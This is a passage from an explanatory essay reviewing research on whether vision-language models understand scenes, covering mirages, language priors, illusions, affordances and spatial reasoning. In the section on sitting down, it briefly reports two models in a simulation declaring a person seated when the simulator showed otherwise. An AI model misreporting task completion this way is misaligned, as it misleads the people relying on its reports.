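Answers are much harder to guess on other benchmarks. Singla and colleagues collected 540 images with questions that mostly require a model to supply an answer instead of choosing one. Six open models, including Qwen3.5-9B, InternVL3.5-8B and Phi-4 Multimodal, answered 40–69% of the original questions correctly with the images and only 5–9% without them. These models are smaller than the ones in the Stanford study, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that multiple-choice options and familiar question patterns account for much of the accuracy that remains without images. The low scores don't show that these models noticed the images were missing, because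 a model that confidently invented wrong details would also score close to zero.

### Why training allows mirages

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, traced mirages to the training loss. Let *Q* be a question, *V* the image and *A* the answer. The best possible model that ignores images has a higher average loss than the best possible model that uses them, and the difference is

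*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*)

Here *H* measures how uncertain the answer remains, first given the question alone and then given the image too. Suppose training contains many pictures with the question "What is the man riding?", and the answer is "horse" in 90% of them and "camel" in the rest. The uncertainty given the question alone is

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.33

If the image always shows whether the animal is a horse or a camel, no uncertainty remains after seeing it. Ignoring every image therefore adds only about 0.33 to the average loss. It would add 0.69 if horses and camels were equally common, and nothing if every answer were "horse".

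This explains why training may give a model little reason to use the image, but mirages have a second cause. Ordinary training data pair each question with a suitable image, so the loss doesn't depend on what the model does when the image is missing or wrong. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then answers as if the most likely image for that question were there. This would also explain why models so often report disease in medical scans they were never given, since people tend to photograph and ask about things worth noticing.

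They tested a remedy in October 2026 on ten open models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma 3 12B and InternVL3-8B. Part of the training paired each question with its proper image, a blank one and two wrong ones, and taught the model to decline in the last three cases. Before this training, the models produced mirages for 45% to 88% of the blank and wrong images, and afterwards for 3% to 18%. They stopped producing mirages for blank images, and most of the remaining ones occurred with wrong images of the right general kind, such as one chest X-ray in place of another. The training also led one model to wrongly decline to answer for about 3.5% to 25% of suitable images across four training runs.

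So a high mirage rate is partly due to a gap in training, and engineers can fill much of that gap. A model could be very good at describing photographs without having learned what to do when there isn't one, and training it to decline when the screen is blank may teach it nothing more about riding. The wrong images are more relevant to our caption, because the model does receive a picture. If we show it an empty beach and ask about the rider's hat, and it describes a straw hat, the description came from the question rather than the image.

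### Textual biases and spurious images

A model asked "What is the man riding?" could answer "horse" without a photograph in two ways. It might go straight from the words of the question to the most likely answer. Or the question might produce internal states like those a photograph of a horse would produce, and the model might then take its answer from them, perhaps along with details such as a brown coat and a worn saddle. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) calls the first route a textual bias and the internal states in the second a spurious image.

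They looked for signs of both in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, using VQA-RAD, MMMU-Pro and a set of medical exam questions called MedXpertQA. They ran each question with and without its image, then labelled the response given with the image. They labelled it as "mirage-like" if the response without the image gave the same answer in similar words, and as "non-mirage-like" if the response without the image stated that an image was needed. Rewording a question sometimes changed the label, which gave them pairs of differently labelled responses to the same image and almost the same question.

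They then trained linear probes to predict the label from the model's activations while the image was present. On these pairs, probes of the main stream of activations were right 57–75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the responses was right 45–67% of the time, so the activations seem to contain a little information about the label that the wording doesn't. Probes that used the difference between the activations with and without the image did far better, reaching 97% in one case. But the labels came from comparing the model's responses in those same two conditions, which gave these probes a considerable advantage.

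To find out which route a model was using, Ben-Levi and colleagues measured how much the question helps it towards the correct answer *a*:

PHI = log *p*(*a* | the question) − log *p*(*a* | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis2.5-2B, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. With natural logarithms, this means that a question typically multiplied the probability of the correct answer by about 3.3 on MMMU-Pro and about 0.66 on VQA-RAD. Yet mirage-like responses were also very common on VQA-RAD. Since the text seemed to help so little there, the researchers suspect that the model was relying on spurious images.

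They present this as a hypothesis. Nobody has yet found a particular spurious image inside a model, altered it, and seen the answer change, as researchers did with the discs in Othello-GPT. If someone did, selection theorists could count that image as a misrepresentation, like the edge people see in the Kanizsa illusion.

When the most likely scene is also the actual one, the mirage-like label can't show whether the model used the image. Suppose a model captions our photograph "a man riding a horse along a beach", and gives the same caption when someone asks for one but forgets to attach the file. Ben-Levi and colleagues would label the first caption mirage-like. But a model that inspected every part of the photograph should also produce that caption, because it is true.

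### Illusions that aren't illusions

Researchers can test whether a model's description comes from the image or from expectation by using pictures that contradict expectation. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two circles of equal size look unequal because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. Models often answer correctly that the two are equal. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) used pictures that only resemble famous illusions, including circles that really differ in size, lines that really are crooked, and ordinary ducks. Many of the vision-language systems available in 2024 treated these pictures as illusions.

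Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, turned this idea into a controlled test of 15 models, called VI-Probe. They started with 27 classic illusions of size, colour and orientation, and made inverted versions in which the correct answer is the opposite. They also made plain versions of both, without the surrounding circles or other patterns that cause the illusion. A model had to answer two opposite questions about a picture, such as whether the circles are the same and whether they are different, and it scored only if it got both right. Here are some of the results, in percent:

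| Model | Classic illusion | Inverted illusion | Plain, original | Plain, inverted | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5 | 20.9 | 92.1 | 50.2 | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4 | 14.1 | 74.5 | 10.7 | 0.13 |

The last column compares the change in accuracy on the illusions with the change on the plain pictures. For GPT-5,

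*R* = (91.72 − 4.45) / (96.55 − 52.24) ≈ 1.97

Recall seems to explain only part of GPT-5's fall from 91.7% to 4.5%, since about half of the fall also occurs when the illusion pattern is removed. The model missed many of the differences in size or angle in the plain pictures too. Adding the pattern lowered its accuracy much further, which is good evidence that the pattern triggered a familiar answer. The smallest Qwen model seems to have had a more basic problem, since it also did badly on the plain inverted pictures. Sun and colleagues conclude that models can fail the same test for different reasons.

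Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On the size illusions, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 64 points for inverted pictures and fell by 84 points for the classic ones. They think the instruction let the models use a visual ability that memory had been suppressing. The instruction may instead have changed GPT-5's usual answer from "same" to "different", which would raise one score and lower the other even if GPT-5 used the picture no better than before.

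To give the standard answer to the Ebbinghaus illusion, a model still has to detect two circles in the image, each surrounded by a ring of other circles. It then takes the answer from memory. A caption could have the same mixed origin, with "horse" coming from the pixels and "riding" from a language prior.

### Five-legged animals and other surprises

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made the mixture easier to see by altering pictures of familiar things. They added a fifth leg to dogs and pumas, a third leg to birds and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They also changed flags, chessboards, game boards and optical illusions, and made grids in which one cell broke the pattern. They asked neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal has. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all scored 100% on the unaltered pictures. On the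 altered ones, they averaged 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers would have been right for the usual version. On animals' legs, they averaged 2.12%.

The models' image encoders had apparently captured the extra legs, since a linear probe on their output gave the right number 95% of the time, but the models' final answers didn't reflect this. Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%. Vo and colleagues think the rest of the picture makes the subject easy to recognise and so prompts the usual answer. They found similar failures in GPT-5 and Grok 4.

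If the horse in our photograph had a fifth leg, a model that outputs "a man riding a horse along a beach" would still be right. If the model also said that the horse has four legs, we would know that this detail came from what it has learned about horses, but we would have no reason to think that the word "horse" did. Different words and answers can come from different sources, so asking whether a whole description comes from the image may be too coarse.

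ContraSense covers a wider range of surprises. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, had GPT-4.1 invent scenes such as a burning ice cube or a giant cat towering over a city, and an image generator draw them. Five people checked the results, leaving 4,698 samples. Each picture comes with six multiple-choice questions, about its objects, colours, numbers, relations and oddities. In November 2026 the researchers reported these scores alongside scores for ordinary generated scenes:

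| Respondent | Surprising scenes (%) | Ordinary scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96.0 | not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.0 | 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-4o | 52.1 | 85.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.0 | 85.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.1 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 37.6 | 81.7 |

LLaVA-NeXT-8B and DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat scored about as badly as the Llama model on the surprising scenes. The study is recent, but all of these models are old.

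The scoring is also strict, because a picture's score is the lowest of its six question scores, so one wrong answer counts as much as six. A model that got each question right 92% of the time, independently of the others, would get all six right for only 0.92⁶, or about 61%, of the pictures. GPT-4.1's 60% is therefore compatible with mostly accurate descriptions that often contain one error. The models still scored substantially lower on surprising scenes than on ordinary ones. But when the researchers replaced the pictures with random noise, the models averaged over 95% on one type of question about the ordinary scenes, so part of the gap may come from those questions being easier.

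### A language prior inside a caption

Most of these studies test models with questions about pictures. *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a task closer to captioning, in which a model fills in a blank in a sentence about an image. In one photograph, some men are playing volleyball on a beach while some women play soccer. The sentence is "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and a model may well complete it with "volleyball".

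For each sentence the researchers measured the language prior by giving the model only the text:

prior = *P*(its own guess) / (*P*(its own guess) + *P*(the correct word))

If the text alone gives "volleyball" a probability of 0.45 and "soccer" 0.05, the prior for volleyball is 0.9, its share of the two probabilities combined. In all five models tested, from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 families, a stronger prior was associated with more mistakes once the image was supplied.

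Fang and colleagues also argue that the models often detect the right evidence and then fail to act on it. When Gemma 3 4B kept its wrong guess after receiving the image, it was right 87.5% of the time on questions whose correct answer was "yes", such as "Are the women playing soccer?", but only 16.1% of the time on questions whose correct answer was "no", such as "Are the women playing volleyball?" A model that answered "yes" to nearly everything would get similar scores, so it's not clear that Gemma had detected the right evidence.

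Using a prior isn't a mistake in itself. Suppose that after "a man riding a", the text alone makes "horse" 60 times as likely as "camel". A system that combined its evidence correctly would output "camel" only if the picture fitted a camel more than 60 times as well as a horse. A sharp photograph of a hump would easily meet that threshold, but a distant silhouette at dusk might not, and "horse" would then be the reasonable caption. Relying on the prior is a mistake only when it outweighs clear evidence. In the photograph of the two games, the evidence was clear enough for a person to complete the sentence correctly.

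### The right part of the picture

Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, removed image content more gradually. They tested seven open models, including Qwen3-VL-32B, Gemma 3 12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, partly on questions about whether a certain object is present. With no image, all seven fell to about chance, so they were using the images. But discarding a random 75% of the image tokens lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by only about 3%.

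When the researchers blacked out only the object's pixels, Qwen3-VL-32B still reported the object as present 90% of the time, down from 96% with the original images. When they blacked out the whole rectangle around it, the rate fell to 74%. The first result is easy to excuse, because blacking out only our horse's pixels would leave a horse-shaped hole under the man, and most people would still say there was a horse in the photograph.

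Errors are harder to excuse in the test where the researchers used an image generator to replace the object with something unrelated, so that the right answer was always "no". LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered "yes" 63% of the time, Gemma 3 12B 50%, Qwen3-VL-32B 35% and Qwen3-VL-4B 27%. The models lean much less towards "yes" when there is no image, so these answers do depend on the image, but partly on the object's surroundings. With our photograph, the equivalent would be a model reporting a horse because of the beach and the rider's boots and posture, after someone had replaced the horse with a motorcycle.

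### Overcoming an expectation

A model that gives the expected answer may lack the visual ability to answer correctly, or it may have the ability and not use it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tried to distinguish these cases by putting examples in the prompt, each with a picture, a question and the correct answer. The tasks were to count legs, name colours and shapes, and judge which way things faced and how they were arranged. The researchers mixed ordinary and altered pictures in the examples and balanced the answers so that copying the most common one wouldn't help.

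In results from October 2026, 16 examples raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen3-VL model, with 235 billion weights, by 27.2 percentage points on altered pictures and by 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The 32-billion version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. This difference suggests that the examples taught the models more than how to format an answer, which should have helped equally on both kinds of picture. Models from four other families, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, also improved overall.

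Some of the gain may have come from a new expectation that pictures would be odd, because in the leg-counting task the largest model gained 29.4 points on altered animals but lost 6.3 on ordinary ones. That expectation alone can't determine whether a stop sign is now a diamond or a circle, however, so the gains in naming shapes and colours must have depended on the pictures. On an ability-based account, then, at least some of these failures hid an ability that was still there, though small models gained much less.

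Vo and colleagues had found that examples of altered pictures, such as five-legged pumas, didn't help their models, and that some models generated text questioning whether the examples were valid. Their study tested different models and didn't use the same balanced sets, so the two findings are compatible.

People also see what they expect, which is why most of us have repeatedly missed a misspelling in our own writing. When Vo and colleagues gave people a limited time with their altered pictures, the scores ranged from about 45% to 96%. Five-legged horses are so rare that anyone who glimpses one should suspect that the extra leg belongs to a second horse behind it. Suppose that one horse photograph in 10,000 really shows a fifth leg, and that a viewer's impression of the number is right 95% of the time. An impression of five legs then multiplies the odds of a fifth leg by 0.95/0.05, or 19,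 but the odds are still more than 500 to 1 in favour of four.

A person who glances at the photograph and wrongly reports four legs has still seen the horse, so the description comes partly from the image. We should say the same of a model's description. But a person given more time can count the legs one by one and correct the mistake, whereas the models Vo and colleagues tested barely improved when asked to check their answers or rely only on the image. Letting o4-mini crop and enlarge the pictures helped a little more, and it did better the longer it worked with these tools, but it used them on only about 30% of the questions.

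## Whether the describer grasps what could happen in the scene

A network could correctly caption a photograph "a man riding a horse along a beach" without grasping what anyone could do there. A person on that beach could sit on the sand, paddle, or follow the hoofprints. The psychologist James Gibson used the term "affordances" for the actions that a scene makes possible for someone in it. The caption leaves out these actions. It also leaves out other things that people understand from the photograph, such as that another wave will come and that the rider would fall if the horse did.

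### Where people would sit

In *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*, Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026) asked 18 vision-language models and 2,043 people 15 questions about 40 photographs of everyday places. The photographs came from the researchers' own unpublished collection, so the models couldn't have learned about them in training. The models, none newer than 2025, included o3, GPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pixtral Large and some very small ones such as Janus Pro 1B.

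Three of the questions tested general knowledge by asking for a description of the scene, the kind of place it was, and ten things in it. Another three, about affordances, asked what one might do there, how a blind person should walk through it, and where one could sit down to rest. The other nine covered sounds, smells and temperature, people's feelings about the place, and how it would change.

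Many of these questions have no single right answer, so Rosenberg and colleagues measured how closely the models' answers resembled people's. A separate program turned each answer into a vector, with similar answers pointing in similar directions. The researchers then calculated what they call the human-calibrated cosine distance:

HCD = (*d* − *LB*) / (*UB* − *LB*)

Here *d* is the median distance between the model's answers and people's answers about a photograph. The lower bound, *LB*, is how far one person's answer typically lies from the average of the other people's answers. The upper bound, *UB*, comes from comparing people's answers about one photograph with the average answer for another, and 95% of those distances fall below it. To take invented numbers, suppose that for our beach *LB* is 0.20, *UB* is 0.70 and a model's *d* is 0.35. Then

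HCD = (0.35 − 0.20) / (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.30

and the model is 30% of the way from an ordinary human answer to an answer about some other place.

With the same instructions that people received, the models scored about 0.18 on general knowledge, which is close to human but not indistinguishable from it. Their affordance answers were, by coincidence, also about 0.18 further from people's than their answers to the other kinds of question. Better instructions brought the models closer to people on feelings, senses and predictions, but made no detectable difference on affordances. The extreme scores also varied by topic:

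| Questions about | Scores above 1 (%) | Scores below 0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 1.2 | 14.0 |
| Affordances | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| Sounds, smells, temperature | 8.6 | 37.4 |
| Feelings | 4.9 | 40.7 |
| Future changes | 0.2 | 54.7 |

A score above 1 means the model's answers were less like people's answers than an answer about a different photograph would usually be. A score below 0 means they were closer to the average human answer than individual people's answers usually are. On this measure, the models did very well at predicting the next five minutes. But an answer such as "waves will roll in and people will come and go" suits almost any photograph of a beach, so a model could give it without detecting that the horse in this one is about to shy.

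The affordance scores have the opposite problem, because a model can lose points for a correct answer that differs from what people said. If most people would sit on the sand and a model suggests a driftwood log, the model's score gets worse even though the log is a good seat. The models also wrote about four times as many words as people did. A model that directed a blind person left into the sea instead of right along the shore might score nearly as well as one that gave the correct direction, since the two answers would share almost every word. To show that the models don't know what people can do in a place, someone would have to check whether the models' suggestions would work.

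The finding that newer models did no better on affordances is also weaker than it sounds. Rosenberg and colleagues found no statistically significant trend, but the estimated trend was toward improvement. A model one standard deviation older was about 0.02 further from people on affordances and 0.04 further on feelings. The margin of error just includes zero for affordances and just excludes it for feelings, so the two trends may well be the same.

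### Six explanations for the affordance gap

Rosenberg and colleagues tested six possible reasons for the gap. The affordance instructions were no longer than the others, so the limit on how much text some models can handle didn't explain it. The models didn't hedge more about affordances, judging by their use of 32 words such as "maybe" and "seems". Their answers also weren't especially stereotyped, since scores below 0 were no more common than for general knowledge.

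The fourth possibility was that the models' image encoders had failed to pass on the layout of the scene. To test this, one of the researchers wrote descriptions with distances and directions, such as an altar 25 metres ahead and up two shallow stairs, and the team gave them to the newest models from the six families in place of the photographs. The models' answers about where to sit became less like people's, their directions for walking hardly changed, and the average score for the two questions went from 0.16 to 0.22. The researchers also gave the descriptions to 800 new participants, who averaged 0.11. Since people could use the text and the models apparently couldn't, Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the encoders weren't the cause.

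A moderate score proves little about what a describer knows. The 800 participants scored 0.18 on the walking question because they had read about the church instead of seeing it, so they mentioned different things. Nobody would conclude that they didn't know how to walk through a church. On the sitting question they scored only 0.04, while the models got much worse without the photographs. This contrast is the study's best evidence for a real gap in what the models know.

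The fifth explanation was that the models don't place themselves in the scene. Telling them they were standing where the camera was, facing into the scene, helped slightly, mostly with sitting, and reduced the number of scores above 1. The models may have lacked a point of view until the prompt gave them one, or the original question may simply have been unclear about where "you" were.

The sixth explanation was that captions rarely mention affordances, because people leave out what every reader can see. Rosenberg and colleagues compared two collections of about 12 million captioned images each with the instructional website WikiHow. The captions contained nearly as many affordance words as words for feelings, but hardly ever addressed a "you" who might act. For example, they described a path through a forest without telling anyone to take it. This is consistent with how people caption horses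 without mentioning that horses hold riders up. The lack of affordances in captions can't be the whole explanation, though, since most vision-language models start from language models trained on a great deal of writing addressed to "you".

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that grasping affordances may require moving through a three-dimensional world, but they didn't test any model that had done so.

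*AFFORDANCE20Q* (June 2026) suggests that the gap isn't limited to pictures. It tested language models on a game of twenty questions in which they had to reason from physical properties to what an object could be used for. Every model in the comparison, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored roughly 20 to 50 percentage points below people. The game didn't require the models to see anything, so poor vision can't explain the result. But it also rewards choosing good questions, so a player could do badly despite knowing what objects are used for.

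### Towers, collisions and intentions

Lake and his colleagues criticised captioning networks for missing the forces, causes and thoughts in a scene, but they had only a few captions as examples. In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2025) used tasks from psychology to test all three areas in GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus and three small open models (Fuyu-8B, Otter and LLaMA-Adapter V2).

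In one task, models judged from photographs whether towers of wooden blocks were stable. People were right only 65.6% of the time, and GPT-4V was the only model significantly better than chance. In another, the models judged how many red blocks would fall if someone removed a grey one, and how responsible the grey block was for keeping the others up. They also saw diagrams of two balls colliding near a gate, and judged whether one would have gone through without the collision. Finally, they saw a blue figure pushing boxes around a grid, either to help a red figure reach a star or to get in its way.

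The researchers compared the models' judgements with people's using *R*², which measures how much of the variation in one set of answers another set accounts for. A value of 1 would be perfect agreement. Here are the models with the strongest positive relation to people's answers:

| Judgement | Best model | *R*², model and people | *R*², individual people and the human average |
|---|---|---|---|
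| Is the tower stable? | GPT-4V | 0.066 | 0.354 |
| How responsible is the grey block? | GPT-4V | 0.027 | 0.268 |
| Would the ball have gone through? | Fuyu-8B | 0.185 | 0.698 |
| Is the blue figure helping? | Otter | 0.038 | 0.858 |

The models did better on the number of falling blocks, where GPT-4V and Fuyu-8B beat a random baseline and came close to people. Some of the other scores hardly reflect judgements, because GPT-4V answered 100 every time to the question about the missing collision, and Claude 3 Opus rated every grey block 100 out of 100 for responsibility.

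It's hard to say what the models were missing, because they also made mistakes about what was in the pictures. Even GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus had trouble counting the boxes in the grid, although there were never more than three. A model that misses a box can't tell whether someone is pushing it out of the way. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues think poor basic vision explains part of the weak performance. They also limited GPT-4V to a single token per answer in the tasks about intentions, so it couldn't reason in writing first.

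In a more recent test, from August 2026, Zhang, Sun and colleagues gave nine leading models a task in which someone asks for an object but can't see everything the listener can (*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*). The right choice depends on what the speaker can see. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models made the self-centred choice on 78% of trials, more like children than adults, but reasoning corrected this in several of them. The same models also attributed too little intention to animated triangles whose movements suggest intentions to most adults. No model resembled typical adults on both tasks, so success at one wasn't a good sign of success at the other.

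### Eye tests

In *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025), Tangtartharakul and Storrs directly tested the basic vision of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Between August and November 2024, they gave the models 51 tests with 1,586 images. More than half of the tests came from sets that clinicians and researchers use to assess people's vision, and the rest came from experimental psychology. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026, but the models date from 2024.

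On average the three models slightly outperformed people at recognising objects, even from outlines or silhouettes. They did much worse at comparing the lengths of lines, matching unfamiliar blobs and separating shapes that overlapped. For example, they named ordinary printed letters about as well as people, but their accuracy dropped considerably when the letters overlapped.

Clinicians usually count a result as a deficit if it falls more than two standard deviations below the average for healthy adults:

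(score − healthy average) / standard deviation < −2

By that standard, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had deficits on 18 of 50 tests, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 16. The number of deficits shows little about how large they were. If healthy adults averaged 98% on a test with a standard deviation of 1 point, a model that scored 95% would have a deficit. All three models did well and badly on much the same tests, and all scored below chance on two tests of matching hidden shapes.

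In the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study*, Storrs says that a person with these results would probably be diagnosed with visual form agnosia. Brain damage can cause this condition, which makes shapes and patterns hard to interpret. People with it usually have trouble recognising objects too, and only a few known patients, like the models, recognise real objects but struggle with geometric shapes or overlapping figures. Storrs thinks the models' training may explain this pattern, because captions name many objects but seldom give the exact size and position of a line.

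Nobody concludes from the patients' test results that they don't understand horses. Someone who can't match two blobs may know exactly how to ride and be able to explain it. So the models' failures with lines and blobs are weak evidence about whether they understand that a man is riding a horse. The failures are more relevant to whether the models grasp details, such as whether the rider's foot is in the stirrup or just behind it.

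Newer models still have trouble with tasks that require looking carefully at several parts of a picture. In 2025, *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* reported that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 failed at comparing images and following lines, and barely beat chance on two versions of these tasks. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), Zhang, Tao and colleagues tested six models on 85 problems, such as tracing a tangled rope or counting the patches of cloth that match a template. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. Coding agents that could write and run programs to analyse the images solved between 24.7% and 50.6%.

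The researchers chose shapes and routes that nobody could sum up in a sentence, so the models probably see ordinary scenes better than these scores suggest. Training also seems to reduce the weakness. *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?* (2026) tested models on pictures of toy-brick designs that are hard to put into words, with questions such as which two stacks were the same. In these results from November 2026, GPT-6 Astra was far ahead of other leading models. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B scored 61.2% after training to reason about such pictures in text alone, and 82.9% after training to tie its reasoning to places in the picture.

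### Telling a model what it can't see

A person blind from birth can't caption our photograph, but if told that a man is on a horse at the edge of the sea, they can explain what is holding him up and what a wave might do. Giving a person or a model the same facts in another form is a good way to distinguish poor vision from a lack of understanding. If they then answer correctly, the problem was in getting the facts from the picture.

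In November 2026, *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash on pictures of coloured cubes, balls, cylinders and cones standing on a grey floor. The models judged which object was closer or taller, which objects touched, which one stood between two others, and whether one would fit through the gap between two others. In one picture, a pink cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap behind it is 1.85, so the cube would fit. But the cube is nearer the camera, so it appears 132 pixels wide and the gap only 60. All three models answered that the cube wouldn't fit. With a map of the floor, all three answered correctly.

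Dan arranged the pictures so that the flat appearance gave the right answer exactly half the time, and measured how much each model depended on it:

gap = accuracy when appearances are right − accuracy when they mislead

On the medium-difficulty pictures, GPT-5.5 scored 96% and 61%, a difference of 35 percentage points. The difference was about 25 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 21 for Opus 5.5. When the models received every object's coordinates and an exact definition of each relation instead of the picture, they answered 99% to 100% of the questions correctly. The exact definition was important for the word "between". For fitting through a gap, the coordinates alone removed the effect of appearances, so the models could already apply the concept of fitting without a definition.

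Dan also asked the models to map each scene from above. The maps mostly put the objects in the right order from near to far, but squashed the distances between them. A photograph does the same thing, and a viewer has to undo it. If *c* is the ratio of depth to width in a plan copied straight from the picture, and *m* the ratio in the model's map, with 1 as the true value for both, then

index = ln(*m*/*c*) / ln(1/*c*)

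is 0 for a map that copies the picture and 1 for one that fully corrects it. For the medium pictures *c* was 0.61. Opus 5.5's maps had a ratio of 0.83, which gives about 0.62, close to the median of 0.60 that Dan reports. GPT-5.5 scored −0.01 and Gemini 3.6 Flash 0.07. People also correct only part of this distortion when they look at real scenes, and Opus 5.5 did about as well as they do.

On a model-based account, Opus 5.5's maps are a good example of partial understanding. They preserve some of the scene's structure, including which things are in front of others, but get the distances wrong by an amount Dan could measure. Such a model could correctly place our horse in front of the rocks but be wrong about whether it could pass between the rocks.

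These results seem to conflict with those of Rosenberg and colleagues, whose models didn't improve when text replaced the photographs. But the models in *CueClash* were newer, and Dan scored whether their answers were true, not whether they resembled people's. Coordinates are also enough to determine whether a cube fits through a gap, but where someone would like to sit depends on more than distances. A model could answer the question about the cube from a description and still lack the knowledge of bodies needed to answer the one about sitting well.

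Other relations are difficult for some models and easy for others. *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs* (Geetha, Rakhmasari and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen3-VL-4B answered about 97% of questions about the colour and number of simple shapes correctly, but only 61.8% of questions about their relative positions. The paper concluded that vision-language models lack true visual understanding, which is far too much to infer from one small model. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) tested ten models on a wide range of spatial questions. All ten scored at least 80% on left and right in the image. They differed much more on left and right from the point of view of a person in the picture, such as our rider, whose left could be our right. Gemini 4 Argon answered the seven questions of this kind correctly in all 35 attempts,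 while a Qwen model with 27 billion weights got six of them wrong every time.

### Being shown and being told

A model may also identify a thing in an image correctly but fail to connect it to relevant facts it has learned. In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) tested seven models from the InstructBLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4V families on facts about landmarks, foods, everyday things and handwritten digits. Some questions named the thing and came with an image of only noise. Others referred to the thing without naming it, such as a question that required adding 17 to "the digit in the image". The models answered 84.70% of the questions correctly when the thing was named, and 42.05% when it was only shown.

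Ashok and colleagues kept only the questions for which a model had correctly identified the thing in the picture and had answered correctly when given both the picture and the name. The difference in scores is therefore hard to explain by a failure to identify the thing or a lack of knowledge about it. But their selection probably made the difference look larger than it is. Keeping questions that a model could answer with the name favours the score with the name, and discarding questions that it could answer by guessing lowers the other score.

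People have similar lapses, as when we recognise an actor but can't think of any of their films until someone mentions the actor's name. The models in this test had to answer immediately. A model that first wrote "this is Stonehenge" would have turned the harder question into the easier one, and many current models do reason in writing before they answer. The failure still matters if, as Sellars thought, describing requires inference, because the models could label the picture but didn't use the label to retrieve what they knew.

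### Trying to sit down

The comparison with blindness has a limit for affordances. Rosenberg and colleagues cite evidence that blind people group colours much as sighted people do, so language can evidently teach people a good deal about things they have never seen. But blind people have sat on chairs and walked on sand, so their ability to understand a beach without sight leaves open whether understanding it requires a body. Rosenberg and colleagues also cite research on children who gained their sight through surgery and used their own movements to work out where one object ended and another began, which a model that receives a single photograph can't do.

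In October 2026, Huang and colleagues gave ten models, including versions of OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable, tasks that ranged from marking where to hold a tool to carrying out household chores in simulated rooms. When the models had to outline the right part of an object, even the best, Gemini 4 Argon, did poorly: the area shared by its outlines and the correct regions was only 44% of the total area they covered. In one case it drew a good box around the part of a pair of scissors to grasp, then chose a grasping point outside that part. Yet Astra completed 80.3% of the 157 planning tasks, which would be very hard to do without knowing what most of the objects were for.

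Eight of the planning tasks required a simulated person to sit down, and all ten models failed every one. Astra got within 20 centimetres of the seat and issued the sit command in five of the eight attempts, and Gemini 4 Argon did so in seven. At one couch, Gemini 4 Argon and a DeepSeek model then stopped after reporting that the person was seated, although the simulator's check showed otherwise.

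The two models had evidently worked out what a couch is for, which is what Rosenberg and colleagues asked about. They may have failed only because the simulated body was hard to control. The check didn't show which condition they had missed, and Huang and colleagues didn't report how people would do with the same controls. But a person who tried to sit and missed the couch would notice immediately, even with their eyes shut. The models had only their observations to go on, and they stopped before confirming that they were sitting.

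## Which behavioural tests could tell understanding from imitation

Researchers usually test a captioning network by comparing its sentences with ones that people wrote for the same photographs. BLEU-2, a standard score, looks at the single words and the pairs of neighbouring words in the network's caption and works out what share of each also occurs in a human caption. If the two captions have the same length, the score is the geometric mean of the two shares. Suppose the human caption is "a man riding a horse along a beach" and a network outputs "a horse riding a man along a beach". All eight of its words match, and so do five of its seven pairs, so

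BLEU-2 = √(8/8 × 5/7) ≈ 0.85

"Someone on horseback at the seaside" is true of the photograph but shares no words with the human caption, so it scores 0.

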